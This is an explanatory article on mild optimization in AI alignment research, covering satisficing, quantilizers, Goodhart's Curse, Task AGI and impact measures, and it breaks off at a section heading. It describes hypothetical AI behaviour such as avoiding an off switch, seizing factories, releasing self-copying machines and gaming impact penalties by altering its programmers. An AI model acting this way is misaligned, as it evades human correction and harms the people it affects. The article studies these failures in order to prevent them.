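# Mild optimization as a requirement for task-directed AGI and in lists of corrigibility principles

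## What it means for an AI not to optimize too hard

Some AI safety researchers want advanced AI systems to optimize mildly, which means pursuing a goal until it is achieved well enough rather than searching for the best possible result. Arbital's *Mild optimization* gives the usual illustration, in which someone tells an AI to paint one car pink, and the AI does so and stops, without trying to improve "the twentieth decimal place of its car-painting score". An AI that does not optimize mildly could respond to the same instruction by filling galaxies with pink cars, because more cars, or more certainty about the first car, would always raise its score a little.

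Arbital was a website for crowdsourced explanations, mainly of mathematics, that also hosted many pages on AI alignment, the problem of building AI whose behaviour fits human intentions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote many of those pages in 2015 and 2016, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued with him in the comments. The discussion forum LessWrong has since added the text to its wiki as *Mild optimization*. Mild optimization is also called "soft optimization", and the Arbital page lists a dozen other names, including "good-not-great optimization" and "optimehzation".

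### From an order to a utility function

Optimization here means searching for plans that will bring about some otherwise unlikely state of the world. LessWrong's *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky revised in May 2026, gives a similar definition. Theorists specify which states a system searches for with a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number. Since a plan can turn out in several ways, they average those numbers, weighting each by the probability of its outcome, to get the plan's expected utility. A maximizer is an agent that always chooses the plan with the highest expected utility.

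The order about the car can be written as a utility function that assigns 1 to any outcome with at least one pink car and 0 to every other outcome. After painting one car, the maximizer still can't be completely sure that it has reached the maximum score of 1, and it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 chance of producing a pink car to one with a 0.999 chance. So it always has more to do, such as making a second pink car in case the first one burns, and then a third. If turning all reachable matter into pink cars makes success very slightly more probable, that plan has the highest expected utility.

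Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* makes the same argument with the enchanted broomstick in Disney's version of *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*. The broomstick's goal is for one cauldron to be at least 90% full by one o'clock. But its cameras or memory might be faulty, so another bucket always raises the probability that the cauldron is full, and the broomstick keeps pouring until the workshop floods.

Other failures come from the wording of the order. Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, which Yudkowsky wrote in March 2016, extends the order to all the cars on Earth and lists some of these failures. The AI might paint everything in the world pink to avoid missing anything that could count as a car. It might use white paint under pink light because white paint is cheaper. Or it might build tiny machines that do the painting and keep copying themselves after the last car is done.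 The owner wanted none of this. Yudkowsky traced the difficulty to the word "just" in "just paint the cars pink".

His list also includes an abort button that stops all the work, including any machines the AI has already started. This relates to corrigibility, which means that an AI does not resist being corrected, changed or shut down by its operators. Most goals give an agent a reason to resist. LessWrong's *Corrigibility* gives the example of an agent that collects stamps. By its present standards, being rewritten to collect bottle caps is worse than carrying on, because it would lead to fewer stamps. A car-painting maximizer has the same reason to avoid the off switch, because it cannot check the paint once it is off. Mildness would weaken that reason without removing it. An AI that needs only a good chance of one pink car gains little by pursuing the last fraction of a percent, but a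 shutdown before it starts painting would still prevent it from doing the task at all.

### Why stronger search makes small errors matter more

Nobody expects to specify an AI's goal without mistakes, and the case for mildness rests on a claim about how a powerful search affects those mistakes. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* starts the argument from an observation in decision analysis. Suppose an agent compares ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of their worth have random errors with a standard deviation of $2. The other five would each lose $20, and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. Each estimate is unbiased, but the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and about nine times in ten that is one of the losing actions.

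The more options an AI compares, the more it tends to overestimate the one it picks. If all the options are equally good and the errors in their scores follow a normal distribution, the top scorer among ten looks better than it is by about 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the top scorer among a thousand by about 3.2. A more capable AI searches through more plans, so it is more likely to find one that the scoring rule overrates. Yudkowsky connected this effect to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. By 2020, contributors to LessWrong were describing mild optimization as a way to mitigate Goodhart's law.

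Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, described a problem besides random error in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), a short comment on Edge.org. When a system optimizes a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", Russell wrote, and if people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable.

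In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth illustrates the remark with a small numerical example. Let the true value of a state of the world be the sum of its happiness, x, and its beauty, y. Neither can be negative, and limited resources keep 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. Beauty is hard to measure, so the optimizer's score, the proxy, counts only happiness. Neth gives the first and last rows below, and the rows between them follow from his formula.

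| Happiness (the proxy score) | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 4.20 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

At first, optimizing the proxy improves the world, because there are spare resources and happiness can rise without reducing beauty. By the time happiness reaches 4, the world is only as good as it was at the start. Raising happiness by the last quarter of a point then eliminates all the remaining beauty. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose 2020 model Neth builds on, proved that an optimizer of this kind eventually drives every feature its score omits to the lowest possible value. This happens because, as long as any beauty remains, the optimizer can give up a little of it and use the freed resources to increase happiness.

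Optimizing a proxy is not always harmful. If the world had started with 2 points of each, for a total of 4, the same ruthless pursuit of happiness would have left it slightly better off, at 4.25. Neth argues that harm is certain only if the world already contains so much of a good the proxy omits that losing all of it would outweigh any gain. He thinks this is plausible of the real world, and his conclusion is close to Arbital's: "Using proxies might be okay if you don't optimize too hard."

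How much optimization is too much depends on the kind of error in the score being optimized. Arbital records a counterexample from the researcher Scott Garrabrant. If the score and the true value follow a joint normal distribution and tend to rise together, the option with the highest score is still the best bet, and probably a very good one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how common very large gaps between the score and the true value are. When large gaps are common enough, pushing the score up can push the true value down. Someone who writes a goal for an AI will seldom know which case applies, which is a reason for the AI to stop optimizing early.

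*AGI is likely to be cautious* objects to Russell's remark on the grounds that an optimizer will go to extremes only if it knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. Stuart Armstrong, in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, also doubted that the remark is obviously true, but he came to think that uncertainty can make matters worse. He imagined an AI running a widget factory, where conventional methods make 10 widgets, efficient ones make 15, and taking over the world makes 10^60. An AI that maximizes widgets has an obvious reason to take over the world, while one that aims for exactly 15 seems to have none.

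Suppose, however, that its utility is −(v − 15)², where v is the number of widgets. The expected utility is then minus the variance of v, minus the squared distance between the mean of v and 15. Good management can keep the mean at 15. The variance comes from accidents, suppliers and people who get in the way, and the AI can always reduce it further by controlling more of them. As with the single pink car, an ordinary target leads to an extreme, in this case extreme reliability. A cautious AI may still be possible, but Armstrong's argument shows that uncertainty alone will not produce one if the AI can act to remove the uncertainty.

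Yudkowsky uses the term "edge instantiation" for cases where an AI meets the letter of a goal in an extreme way that whoever set the goal did not intend. The main example in LessWrong's *Edge instantiation*, which he last edited in March 2016, comes from Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AIs the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky answered that a powerful AI would cover everything within reach with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard's goal did not specify the size of a smile, and the smaller each smile is, the more of them fit. On this account, ambiguity is only part of the problem, because an AI that picked at random among all the things that count as smiles might well pick an ordinary one, whereas a maximizer tends to pick an extreme one.

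Prohibiting one extreme solution tends to lead the AI to another. If the owner of the flooded workshop forbids the AI to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it can stay under the limit by building small helpers that build more helpers to carry the water. Yudkowsky concluded that, unless someone finds another solution, designers need to do at least one of three things. They could give the AI an account of everything people value, so that no important variable is left out. They could build an AI that avoids large effects of any kind. Or they could build one that optimizes only to a limited degree, at every stage of its thinking. This last kind of AI would still misread unclear orders, but it would not systematically favor the worst readings.

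### Task AGI and the Sovereign

The first of those options is the most ambitious, and doubts about it led MIRI's writers to consider more modest kinds of AI. They borrowed the terms "Sovereign" and "genie" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A Sovereign is an AI that pursues long-term goals for the world on its own, while a genie carries out orders. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* calls the genie a Task AGI, meaning an artificial general intelligence, able to work across many fields, that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with bounded effort.

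Yudkowsky thought that a Task AGI might be easier to make safe than a Sovereign. It can ask its users questions before and during a task, provided it notices that something is unclear. Each task is limited in space and time. The users also have less to explain. Telling an AI what counts as curing cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than telling it everything that matters to human beings, which a Sovereign would need to know.

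The fourth reason is that a Task AGI can work with limited powers, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Alignment Forum's *Limited AGI*, which Yudkowsky last updated in February 2017, derives from this the practical rule that it is safer not to run a dangerous search at all than to run it and rely on getting the right answer. According to the same page, however, the limits would be hard to keep, because greater ability is useful for almost any task, so an AI would nearly always have a reason to acquire it.

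According to Arbital, moving from a Sovereign to a Task AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult" and still leave the AI strong enough for a few very important tasks. But whoever gives a Task AGI its orders holds great power, and faces the temptations that come with it, for as long as the system runs, whereas a Sovereign's makers face them mainly while they are building it. Yudkowsky advised researchers to think about Sovereigns first, since people who started with the easier case might never notice some of the problems.

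Christiano was not persuaded that the distinction added much safety. He considered an AI that mostly predicts what instruction a person would give and only occasionally asks. If the original genie was safe, he argued, the new system can fail badly only when it predicts badly, and he did not think mistaken guesses about people's wishes were the kind of error that causes a catastrophe. But a genie that has to consult a human at every important decision would soon be too slow to be useful.

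Yudkowsky replied that other optimization inside the system could find the proposals that a person would approve by mistake. He thought it more than 50% likely that a Sovereign is much harder to build than a careful genie. The two also disagreed about method. In the comments on Arbital's list of open problems, Christiano proposed having the AI learn nearly everything on the list from human judgments, large side effects included, and working by hand only on what learning could not handle. He said that which parts would prove hard was an empirical question. Yudkowsky worried that the answer might come only once the stakes were too high.

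### A second line of defence

Giving an AI a limited task does not make it a mild optimizer, as the example of the single pink car shows, so Yudkowsky treated mildness as a separate requirement for a Task AGI. According to Arbital, one of the main reasons very capable AI is hard to align is that powerful optimization stresses every weak point in the system, from how the goal is stated to any rule against side effects. A mild optimizer would put less stress on all of them, so a small flaw might never matter.

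That is a reason to want mildness in addition to a sound goal, but Yudkowsky warned against accepting mildness as a substitute for one. He drew on computer security, where engineers try to make each part safe by itself, then assume it has a flaw anyway and design the rest of the system to cope. On this view, designers who know of a mistake in the AI's goal have to correct it, however mild the AI is. They should treat mildness as a fallback that they do not plan to use.

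The fallback can also be flawed. Mildness has to be defined like any other requirement, and according to Arbital, a strong search may find a loophole in the definition that allows a great deal of optimization. Yudkowsky still thought an imperfect version was worth having, because as long as it held, it would keep other errors from becoming disasters.

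## Satisficing and quantilizing: proposals up to 2015

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for settling on an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A house buyer who satisfices decides what a house must have, then takes the first one they see that meets the standard. Simon was describing people and other living things, which seldom have the time or knowledge to compare every option. Nick Bostrom applied the idea to machines in *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on the risks of very capable AI. According to *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, he suggested that designers could build an AI to satisfice its expected reward instead of maximizing it.

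House buyers stop looking partly because looking is tiring, but further search may take a powerful AI little effort. Its designers therefore have to build a stopping point into how it makes decisions. They could cap the utility function or set a threshold for expected utility, and the two methods give quite different results.

### A cap on utility and a threshold for plans

The utility function for the pink car is already capped at 1, but the cap does not restrain a maximizer. A plan's expected utility under this function is its probability of producing a pink car. The agent can always push that probability a little closer to 1, and the function does not penalize the effort.

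According to Arbital, an agent that maximizes expected utility will use all the energy in the universe, if it can, whenever every plan has a slightly better alternative that uses one more erg (a ten-millionth of a joule). This condition can hold just as easily for a utility function with an upper bound as for one without.

A threshold changes the decision rule itself. Under Arbital's version, the AI may carry out any plan whose expected utility is at least 0.95. If it considers buying a tin of pink paint and hiring a painter, and gives that plan a 0.97 chance of success, it can go ahead, and the rule gives it no reason to look for a better plan. This improves on the maximizer because it at least permits mild behaviour.

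But the rule permits extreme behaviour too. A plan with a 0.99999999 chance of producing a pink car also clears 0.95, even if it involves taking over every paint factory on Earth. The rule doesn't rank the plans that pass, so the outcome depends on which one the AI considers first. Taylor and colleagues illustrate this with an AI told to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips, with a threshold of 99.9% probability of success. The first strategy it considers might be to "make as many paper clips as is physically possible", since that plan is short to describe and needs no stopping point. The plan may well pass, because gross overproduction is a reliable way to reach a minimum. According to the agenda, Bostrom acknowledged this flaw. Satisficing would work if AI systems always found easy strategies before extreme ones, but nobody has shown that they would.

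Moving the threshold does not help much. Lowering it admits more ordinary plans without excluding any extreme ones, and raising it tends to exclude the ordinary plans first, because they are less certain to work. Adding an upper limit also fails. If the rule accepted only plans with a chance of success between 0.95 and 0.96, the AI could seize the paint factories and add a lottery that cancels the scheme 4.5% of the time. The AI could also meet the threshold by building a maximizer to do the job, a possibility that became a central worry in later work on mild optimization.

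The threshold provides no rule for choosing among the plans that pass. Ideally, such a rule would favour the sort of plan a sensible person might choose, without requiring the designers to list everything that could go wrong.

### Jessica Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at MIRI, proposed such a rule in 2015 in *Quantilizers*, whose subtitle calls them a safer alternative to maximizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing. The agent still needs a utility function, but it also needs a base distribution γ that gives every available action a probability. This distribution might weight actions by how likely a person would be to perform them. The agent also needs a fraction q, such as 0.1 or 0.01.

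A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility, keeps the top-ranked actions that together hold a share q of the base probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to their base probabilities. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates this formally. An action a with base probability γ(a) gets probability γ(a)/q if it is above the cut-off and 0 if it is below. An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability.

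The "top 1%" therefore means 1% of the base probability, however many actions that includes. A thousand bizarre schemes that hardly anyone would try may together have less base probability than one familiar plan.

The abstract of Taylor's paper mentions an AI that has to make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Suppose the AI can choose from only four plans. The table gives invented values for each plan's expected gain, the probability that a human investor would choose it, and the probability that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would.

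| Plan | Expected gain | Base probability | Probability under the quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the money in the bank | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Buy an index fund | 5 | 0.292 | 0.20 |
| Research companies and buy undervalued shares | 9 | 0.007999 | 0.7999 |
| Crash the market and profit from the fall | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |

Crashing the market has the highest expected gain, followed by careful research. Their combined base probability is 0.008, so the quantilizer fills the rest of its 0.01 from the index fund. Dividing each share by 0.01 gives the last column. A maximizer would crash the market every time, while the quantilizer does so once in 10,000 times and otherwise acts like a fairly good investor.

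With q = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As q approaches 0, it tends toward choosing the best action that has any base probability. MIRI described a quantilizer with a human base distribution as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. The utility function lets it find better plans than most people would choose, while the base distribution γ keeps it close to plans that people do choose. MIRI gave the example of an AI that has to cure cancer and could reduce cancer rates by increasing the rate of some other terminal illness. If that plan has very low probability under γ, a quantilizer is unlikely to choose it, however high its score under the flawed utility function.

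Suppose the threshold is an expected utility of 0.95, and one in twenty of the plans people would choose meets it. An AI that picks only among those plans, with the same relative odds as people do, is a quantilizer with q = 0.05. Taylor's proposal supplies what the threshold rule lacks, a way to choose among acceptable plans.

A quantilizer with a fixed q limits how hard it optimizes, but the limit does not depend on what the task requires. If half of all ordinary plans would get the car painted, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 still chooses only from the top 1%.

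### The bound on harm

Taylor proved that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of choosing straight from the base distribution. The proof is short. A quantilizer never raises the probability of any action by more than a factor of 1/q. Let c(a) be the harm done by action a, with no harm less than zero, and let Q(a) be the probability that the quantilizer chooses a. Then

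Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The sum on the left is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution γ. By MIRI's figures, picking from the top 10% of actions therefore causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as relying on γ, and picking from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much.

In the stock market example, suppose that a crash does a million units of harm and the other plans do none. A human investor crashes the market with probability one in a million, so the expected harm under the base distribution is 1 unit. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise this to at most 100 units, and it reaches 100 here because the crash ranks highest. If the crash ranked below the cut-off, the expected harm would be zero. A maximizer that ranks the crash first causes the full million units of harm.

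A programmer could approximate this quantilizer by drawing 100 actions from the base distribution and taking the one with the highest expected utility. A one-in-a-million plan would have 100 chances to be drawn, so the probability of choosing it would be at most 100 in a million, even if the AI chose it whenever it was drawn.

The utility function doesn't appear in the inequality, so the bound holds even when that function is badly wrong and the AI is very good at finding plans the function overrates. This addresses the worry behind Goodhart's Curse, that a more capable AI compares more options and so picks one with a larger error. If q and γ stay the same, a quantilizer that becomes much better at judging plans still can't make a rare plan more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ.

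The bound is only relative, however, and 100 times a small harm can still be too much. If gains and harms in the example are on the same scale, the four plans give these results:

| Strategy | Expected gain | Expected harm | Gain minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the base distribution (q = 1) | 2.23 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.3 | 5.11 | 3.33 | 1.78 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.01 | 8.30 | 100.00 | −91.70 |
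| Maximize | 1,000.00 | 1,000,000.00 | −999,000.00 |

Being a little selective helps here, because it shifts the AI from the bank to the index fund at little extra risk. At q = 0.01 the AI is far safer than a maximizer but still much worse than the human investor it started from. Designers who could see only the gains would be tempted to keep lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, describes quantilizing as risky because designers can adjust a parameter in a way that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. To choose q well, designers would need to estimate the harm hidden in the base distribution. They are unlikely to have a good estimate, because if they knew which actions were harmful, they could have given those actions lower utility.

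### The adversary that makes quantilizing optimal

Many strategies are less extreme than maximizing, and Taylor's case for quantilizing in particular depends on an assumption about hidden harm. The designers cannot say which actions are harmful, but they believe that the average harm under the base distribution is at most k. Beyond that they assume the worst, as if an adversary could see the AI's strategy and then spread the harm over the actions in the most damaging way that keeps the average within k.

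The adversary does best by putting all the harm on one action. If that action has base probability γ(a), the adversary can make its harm as large as k/γ(a) within the limit, so rare actions can carry very large harms. An AI that chooses the action with probability S(a) then causes an expected harm of k × S(a)/γ(a). The adversary therefore chooses an action whose probability the AI has raised by the largest factor above its base level. The market crash is such an action. With k = 1 and a base probability of one in a million, the adversary can assign it up to a million units of harm.

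To keep the worst case down to k/q, the AI must not raise the probability of any action by more than a factor of 1/q. The AI that gets the most expected utility within that limit is a quantilizer, which raises the probability of the best action as far as allowed, then does the same for the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. Its guaranteed result is the expected utility of its choice minus k/q. If this is below zero and doing nothing would score zero, the cautious decision is to do nothing.

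The argument also counts against some similar-looking designs, such as an AI that chooses the single action with the best weighted sum of two scores, one for utility and one for resemblance to human behaviour. Ryan Carey points out that this offers no protection against the adversary when the actions form a continuous range, such as the possible angles of a steering wheel. Each exact angle has a base probability of zero, so the adversary can attach unlimited harm to the chosen one without changing the average. In *When to use quantilization*, he extends the objection to methods that alternate between imitating people and optimizing, since they too can settle on one fixed action. A quantilizer avoids the problem because it spreads its choice over many actions and favours none of them by more than the permitted factor.

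Real environments seldom contain an adversary of this kind, but the assumption is more reasonable than it sounds, because an AI that searches for high scores under a flawed utility function will tend to find harmful actions that the function does not penalize.

The assumption that hidden effects are never good is harder to defend. Suppose that half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 units and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000. The average hidden effect under the base distribution is zero, which looks safe. But if the utility function ranks the harmful half first, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose only from that half and cause 1,000 units of hidden harm every time, because it excludes the beneficial actions that offset the harmful ones in the average.

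Carey worked out how the guarantees depend on whether hidden benefits and harms are limited. Taylor's result still holds if hidden benefits have an upper limit, although the guarantee weakens as the limit rises. If hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee. If the harms are limited and the benefits are not, either imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than quantilizing.

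Carey thought that a fully general, autonomous AI belonged in the case where both are unlimited, because even ordinary actions could have very far-reaching effects. He left the question open for narrower tasks. He set three demanding conditions for quantilizing to suit a task. First, doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator had to be enough. Second, people had to have conveyed everything important through either the utility function or their own behaviour, which means they could forget to mention a danger as long as they didn't often cause it themselves. Third, the AI had to avoid making very large unseen benefits rarer.

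### Finding a base distribution

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten one. A random apple is very likely to be fine, even if nobody has inspected any of them. Much of the method's appeal is that designers can similarly trust a class of actions without trusting any particular action in it. But someone has to supply a class in which nearly all the actions are safe and some are good enough for the task.

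Taylor and colleagues called finding a suitable base distribution the main problem with quantilizers. An action drawn at random from the distribution has to be safe, and one drawn from its top 1% has to be likely to accomplish the task. Human behaviour might meet both conditions for painting a car. For curing cancer, nearly everything a person might do would fail, and so would most of the top 1%. Designers could add bolder plans to the distribution, but they would then have to show that the additions were safe, and the base distribution was supposed to make that kind of judgment unnecessary.

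The safety condition is also strict. If the designers can accept a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and want to use q = 0.01, the base distribution must lead to disaster no more than once in 100 million choices. They could not establish that by watching a few thousand people at work. MIRI also noted that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A guarantee of no more than 100 times the usual harm gives little protection when ordinary behaviour is already dangerous.

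Human behaviour is the obvious source for a base distribution, but it isn't simple to use. A very accurate model of a particular person might predict a single action with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate model would offer more variety, but some of it would come from the model's mistakes, which the quantilizer could select. Later researchers explored learned base distributions at length. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) showed in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* that keeping an advanced agent close to a learned model of trusted behaviour can fail to control it.

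People may also change their behaviour once they know that a machine is ranking it. The discussion under *When to use quantilization* gives the example of a school that picks a teacher at random from those whose pupils score above some level on a test. This works well if only a limited amount of the measured performance is fake. If every teacher learns to exploit the test as far as possible, there may be no such limit, and the school can then infer little from the bound about the teachers it will get.

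### Harm that builds up over several choices

Taylor's bound covers a single choice, but most tasks require many. MIRI reported that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where an agent makes a series of decisions.

Suppose crashing the market takes one particular trade on each of three successive days, and a human investor makes each trade independently with probability 1 in 100. The probability of all three is again one in a million. An AI with q = 0.01 chooses afresh each day, and the dangerous trade always ranks first. Because that trade has exactly 1% of the day's base probability, it makes up the entire top 1%, so the AI is certain to make it. After three days the market crashes, and the AI has caused the full million units of harm, as a maximizer would.

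The AI kept to the rule on each of the three days, raising the probability of a trade by a factor of 100 each time, but the three factors multiply to a million. Over n choices, the bound can grow from 1/q to (1/q)^n when harm depends on the whole sequence. No single trade was especially strange, so checking each trade separately would not have revealed the danger.

The multiplication does not occur if each choice does harm independently of the others. The total harm is then a sum, and since each part is at most 1/q times its base level, so is the total. Vanessa Kosoy used an assumption of this type in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018). A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of a task in which each action affects the situation the agent faces next. Kosoy replaced Taylor's unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward, and described the result as essentially an extension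 of repeated quantilizing with independent costs. The assumption fits a task in which every mistake does its own damage, such as sorting parcels, but not a plan whose steps are harmless until the last one is in place.

Another response is to quantilize only once, over complete sequences of actions. The three-day plan to crash the market then has a base probability of one in a million, so the AI chooses it at most one time in 10,000, and the expected harm from it is back to at most 100 units. But the designers now need a base distribution over whole courses of action, which is harder to obtain than one over single steps. The factor of 100 also has to cover the entire project. It is roughly enough to make six or seven coin flips all come up heads, which is little help in a project that involves thousands of decisions.

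### Good plans that are rare

The limit on rare actions also applies to good ones. If people trying to cure a disease would find the right treatment once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will find it at most once in ten million. To make success likely, the designers would have to reduce q to about one in a billion, and the expected harm could then be a billion times that of the base distribution.

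*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes from this trade-off that quantilizing a generative model would make it more powerful only to the extent that it also made it more dangerous. A generative model is an AI trained to produce new examples of the kind of data it has seen, such as text, and one trained on human behaviour could serve as the base distribution. Quantilizing it would also take a lot of computation, because taking the best of 100 samples means generating all 100, and each further halving of q doubles that number.

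One reader replied that this was the wrong comparison, because a quantilizer is meant to be safer than an AI that isn't based on human behaviour at all, in cases where the base distribution is safe and the task doesn't require much selection. That seems right, and it also shows that the method suits only a narrow range of tasks. It is most useful where people already succeed fairly often and the designers want somewhat better results.

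Taylor proposed "targeted impact" as a way to escape the trade-off. According to MIRI, the designers would specify a restricted domain in which the quantilizer has low impact, without requiring low impact overall, and might then get much of the benefit of maximizing without a proportional increase in cost. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* reports difficulty following the argument, since the proposal seemed to produce the same algorithm as ordinary quantilizing.

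Arbital raises a related objection but describes the method differently from Taylor. In its account, a quantilizer estimates outcomes relative to a null action, roughly what would happen if the AI did nothing, and then aims for an outcome somewhere in the top 1%. Taylor's definition ranks actions, and its baseline is a distribution over actions an agent might take.

The difference matters even for the pink car. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that someone will paint the car pink if the AI does nothing. On a literal reading of Arbital's description, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can raise that chance by a factor of at most 100, to 1%, so it will usually leave the car as it is. Under Taylor's definition, the base distribution could be what people do when someone asks them to paint a car pink. Most of them paint the car, so the quantilizer almost certainly will too.

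One advantage of Arbital's version is that it discourages any outcome that would be improbable without the AI, including outcomes the AI could cause through an ordinary action. Taylor's version limits only how much more likely an action becomes than under the base distribution. If a common action has a disastrous result in some unusual situation, the designers rely on the base distribution for that situation to give the action a low probability.

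Arbital objects that good long-run outcomes may currently be very improbable, in which case a quantilizer would try to make its policies fall short of them. The objection is strongest when the baseline is inaction, because doing nothing won't cure a disease. A base distribution of plans from capable people working on the cure gives the AI a better start, but the AI still cannot make any one plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that distribution.

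## Mild optimization beside limited tasks, low impact and conservatism, 2015 to 2016

A quantilizer that starts from human behaviour keeps to familiar methods, rarely does anything drastic and stops short of the best plan it could find. On Arbital, Yudkowsky treats these as separate properties that are all part of what "just" means in "just paint the car pink".

A limited task has a goal bounded in space, time and effort. Arbital calls this "taskiness", and other writers call it taskishness. Low impact limits the side effects. Conservatism limits what the AI counts as an example of the goal and which methods it may use. Mild optimization limits how hard the AI searches, whether for a better paint job, a smaller side effect or a more typical method.

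None of the four is enough by itself. The table gives, for each one, a plan that has that property and still goes wrong.

| Property | What it bounds | A plan that has the property and goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Limited task | What the order asks for | Paint one car, then take over the world's paint factories to be surer that it stays pink |
| Low impact | Side effects | Paint the car, then alter people's brains so that nobody notices |
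| Conservatism | Which examples and methods count | Paint every car in the country, using ordinary paint and ordinary painters |
| Mildness | How hard the AI searches | Release painting machines that copy themselves, because that plan came up first and seemed good enough |

Limiting the task fails, as capping utility does, because the AI can always make success a little more certain. Low impact and conservatism fail in less familiar ways.

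### Low impact and the empty house

The case for low impact rests on the hope that big changes are much simpler to define than bad ones. Which changes are bad depends on everything people value, so a designer who tried to list them would probably leave something out. An AI that avoided all big changes, or checked them with its users first, would avoid the big bad ones without anyone having to list them. Arbital's *Low impact* adds that a list of forbidden changes is likely to fail when the AI gains new powers, because nobody will have listed things that it could not do before.

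To build such an AI, designers need an impact measure, a formula that scores how much the AI's actions change the world, which they can then use as a penalty. A natural first attempt compares a plan π with π₀, the plan of doing nothing:

impact(π) = E[distance(outcome of π, outcome of π₀)].

E stands for expected value. If the distance grows as more atoms end up in different places, painting one car scores low and covering a continent with factories scores high.

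Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein worked on a more practical version. Designers pick a few key features of the world, and the AI forecasts them twice, once assuming it carries out the plan and once assuming it does nothing. The impact is the difference between the two forecasts. Taylor and colleagues illustrate the main weakness with the example of an AI that has to build a house. It should not tear down the neighbours' houses for materials, which would be a large side effect. But the owner may live in the finished house for years, and the measure also counts the resulting effects on the owner's career and the local economy. The AI can therefore lower its measured impact by building the house and keeping the owner out.

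A stronger search finds worse plans of the same type. One Arbital example is an AI that has to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. It might kill enough people to keep the yearly number of deaths where it would have been without the cure, or alter its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing. It might even spread across galaxies to keep all other matter as close as possible to the state it would otherwise have been in. That would be an enormous intervention, but the formula measures only the distance from the outcome of doing nothing, which the AI has made very small.

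One fix is to exempt everything that follows from completing the task. This covers the owner living in the house and people noticing that the car is pink. But if the AI uses paint made of tiny self-copying machines, the exemption also covers their spread, because that follows from painting the car.

Taylor and colleagues hoped that a formal theory of causation could help separate follow-on effects, which happen because the AI has achieved its goal, from other side effects. They acknowledged that this distinction would not always match the one between unwanted and acceptable effects. For example, a badly built house may collapse, which is an unwanted follow-on effect, and spending money on bricks is an acceptable side effect of the other kind.

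Arbital considers exempting only typical consequences from an impact measure. Most ways of painting a car lead people to notice the new colour, and very few lead to a plague of machines. This rule works for the car but not for shutting down a nuclear power station, where the AI should try to prevent any release of radiation, even if such shutdowns typically release some. To get both cases right, the rule has to separate acceptable consequences from unacceptable ones, a judgment designers hoped to avoid by using impact measures. Arbital suggests a more modest use of these measures, in which the AI lists every large effect of its plan and the operators decide which ones to allow.

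An impact measure can also fail by penalizing everything equally. Any movement disturbs the air, and a small disturbance can grow into different weather a year later. If the measure counts every displaced molecule, painting a car and deliberately causing a hurricane both score near the maximum, and the penalty no longer affects the AI's choice. This failure might appear late, because a weak AI that foresees few consequences could behave well throughout training and stop doing so once it understood that everything it does affects the weather.

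Armstrong noticed a different problem, which arises when two AIs have the same task and each would do all of it if the other failed. Each compares its plan with doing nothing, in which case the other AI would do the same work. Each therefore calculates that its own impact is close to zero, however much the two change the world together.

Designers must also decide how heavily to weigh the penalty against the task. Arbital describes a formula on a whiteboard in which the penalty was a fraction whose denominator could come very close to zero. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort reducing tiny probabilities of vast penalties. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces a fixed weight with one that the system adjusts as it runs, and gives formal guarantees about how often violations will occur. That helps with the size of the penalty, but someone still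 has to supply a scoring function that identifies the right effects.

### Burritos, screwdrivers and how narrow a concept should be

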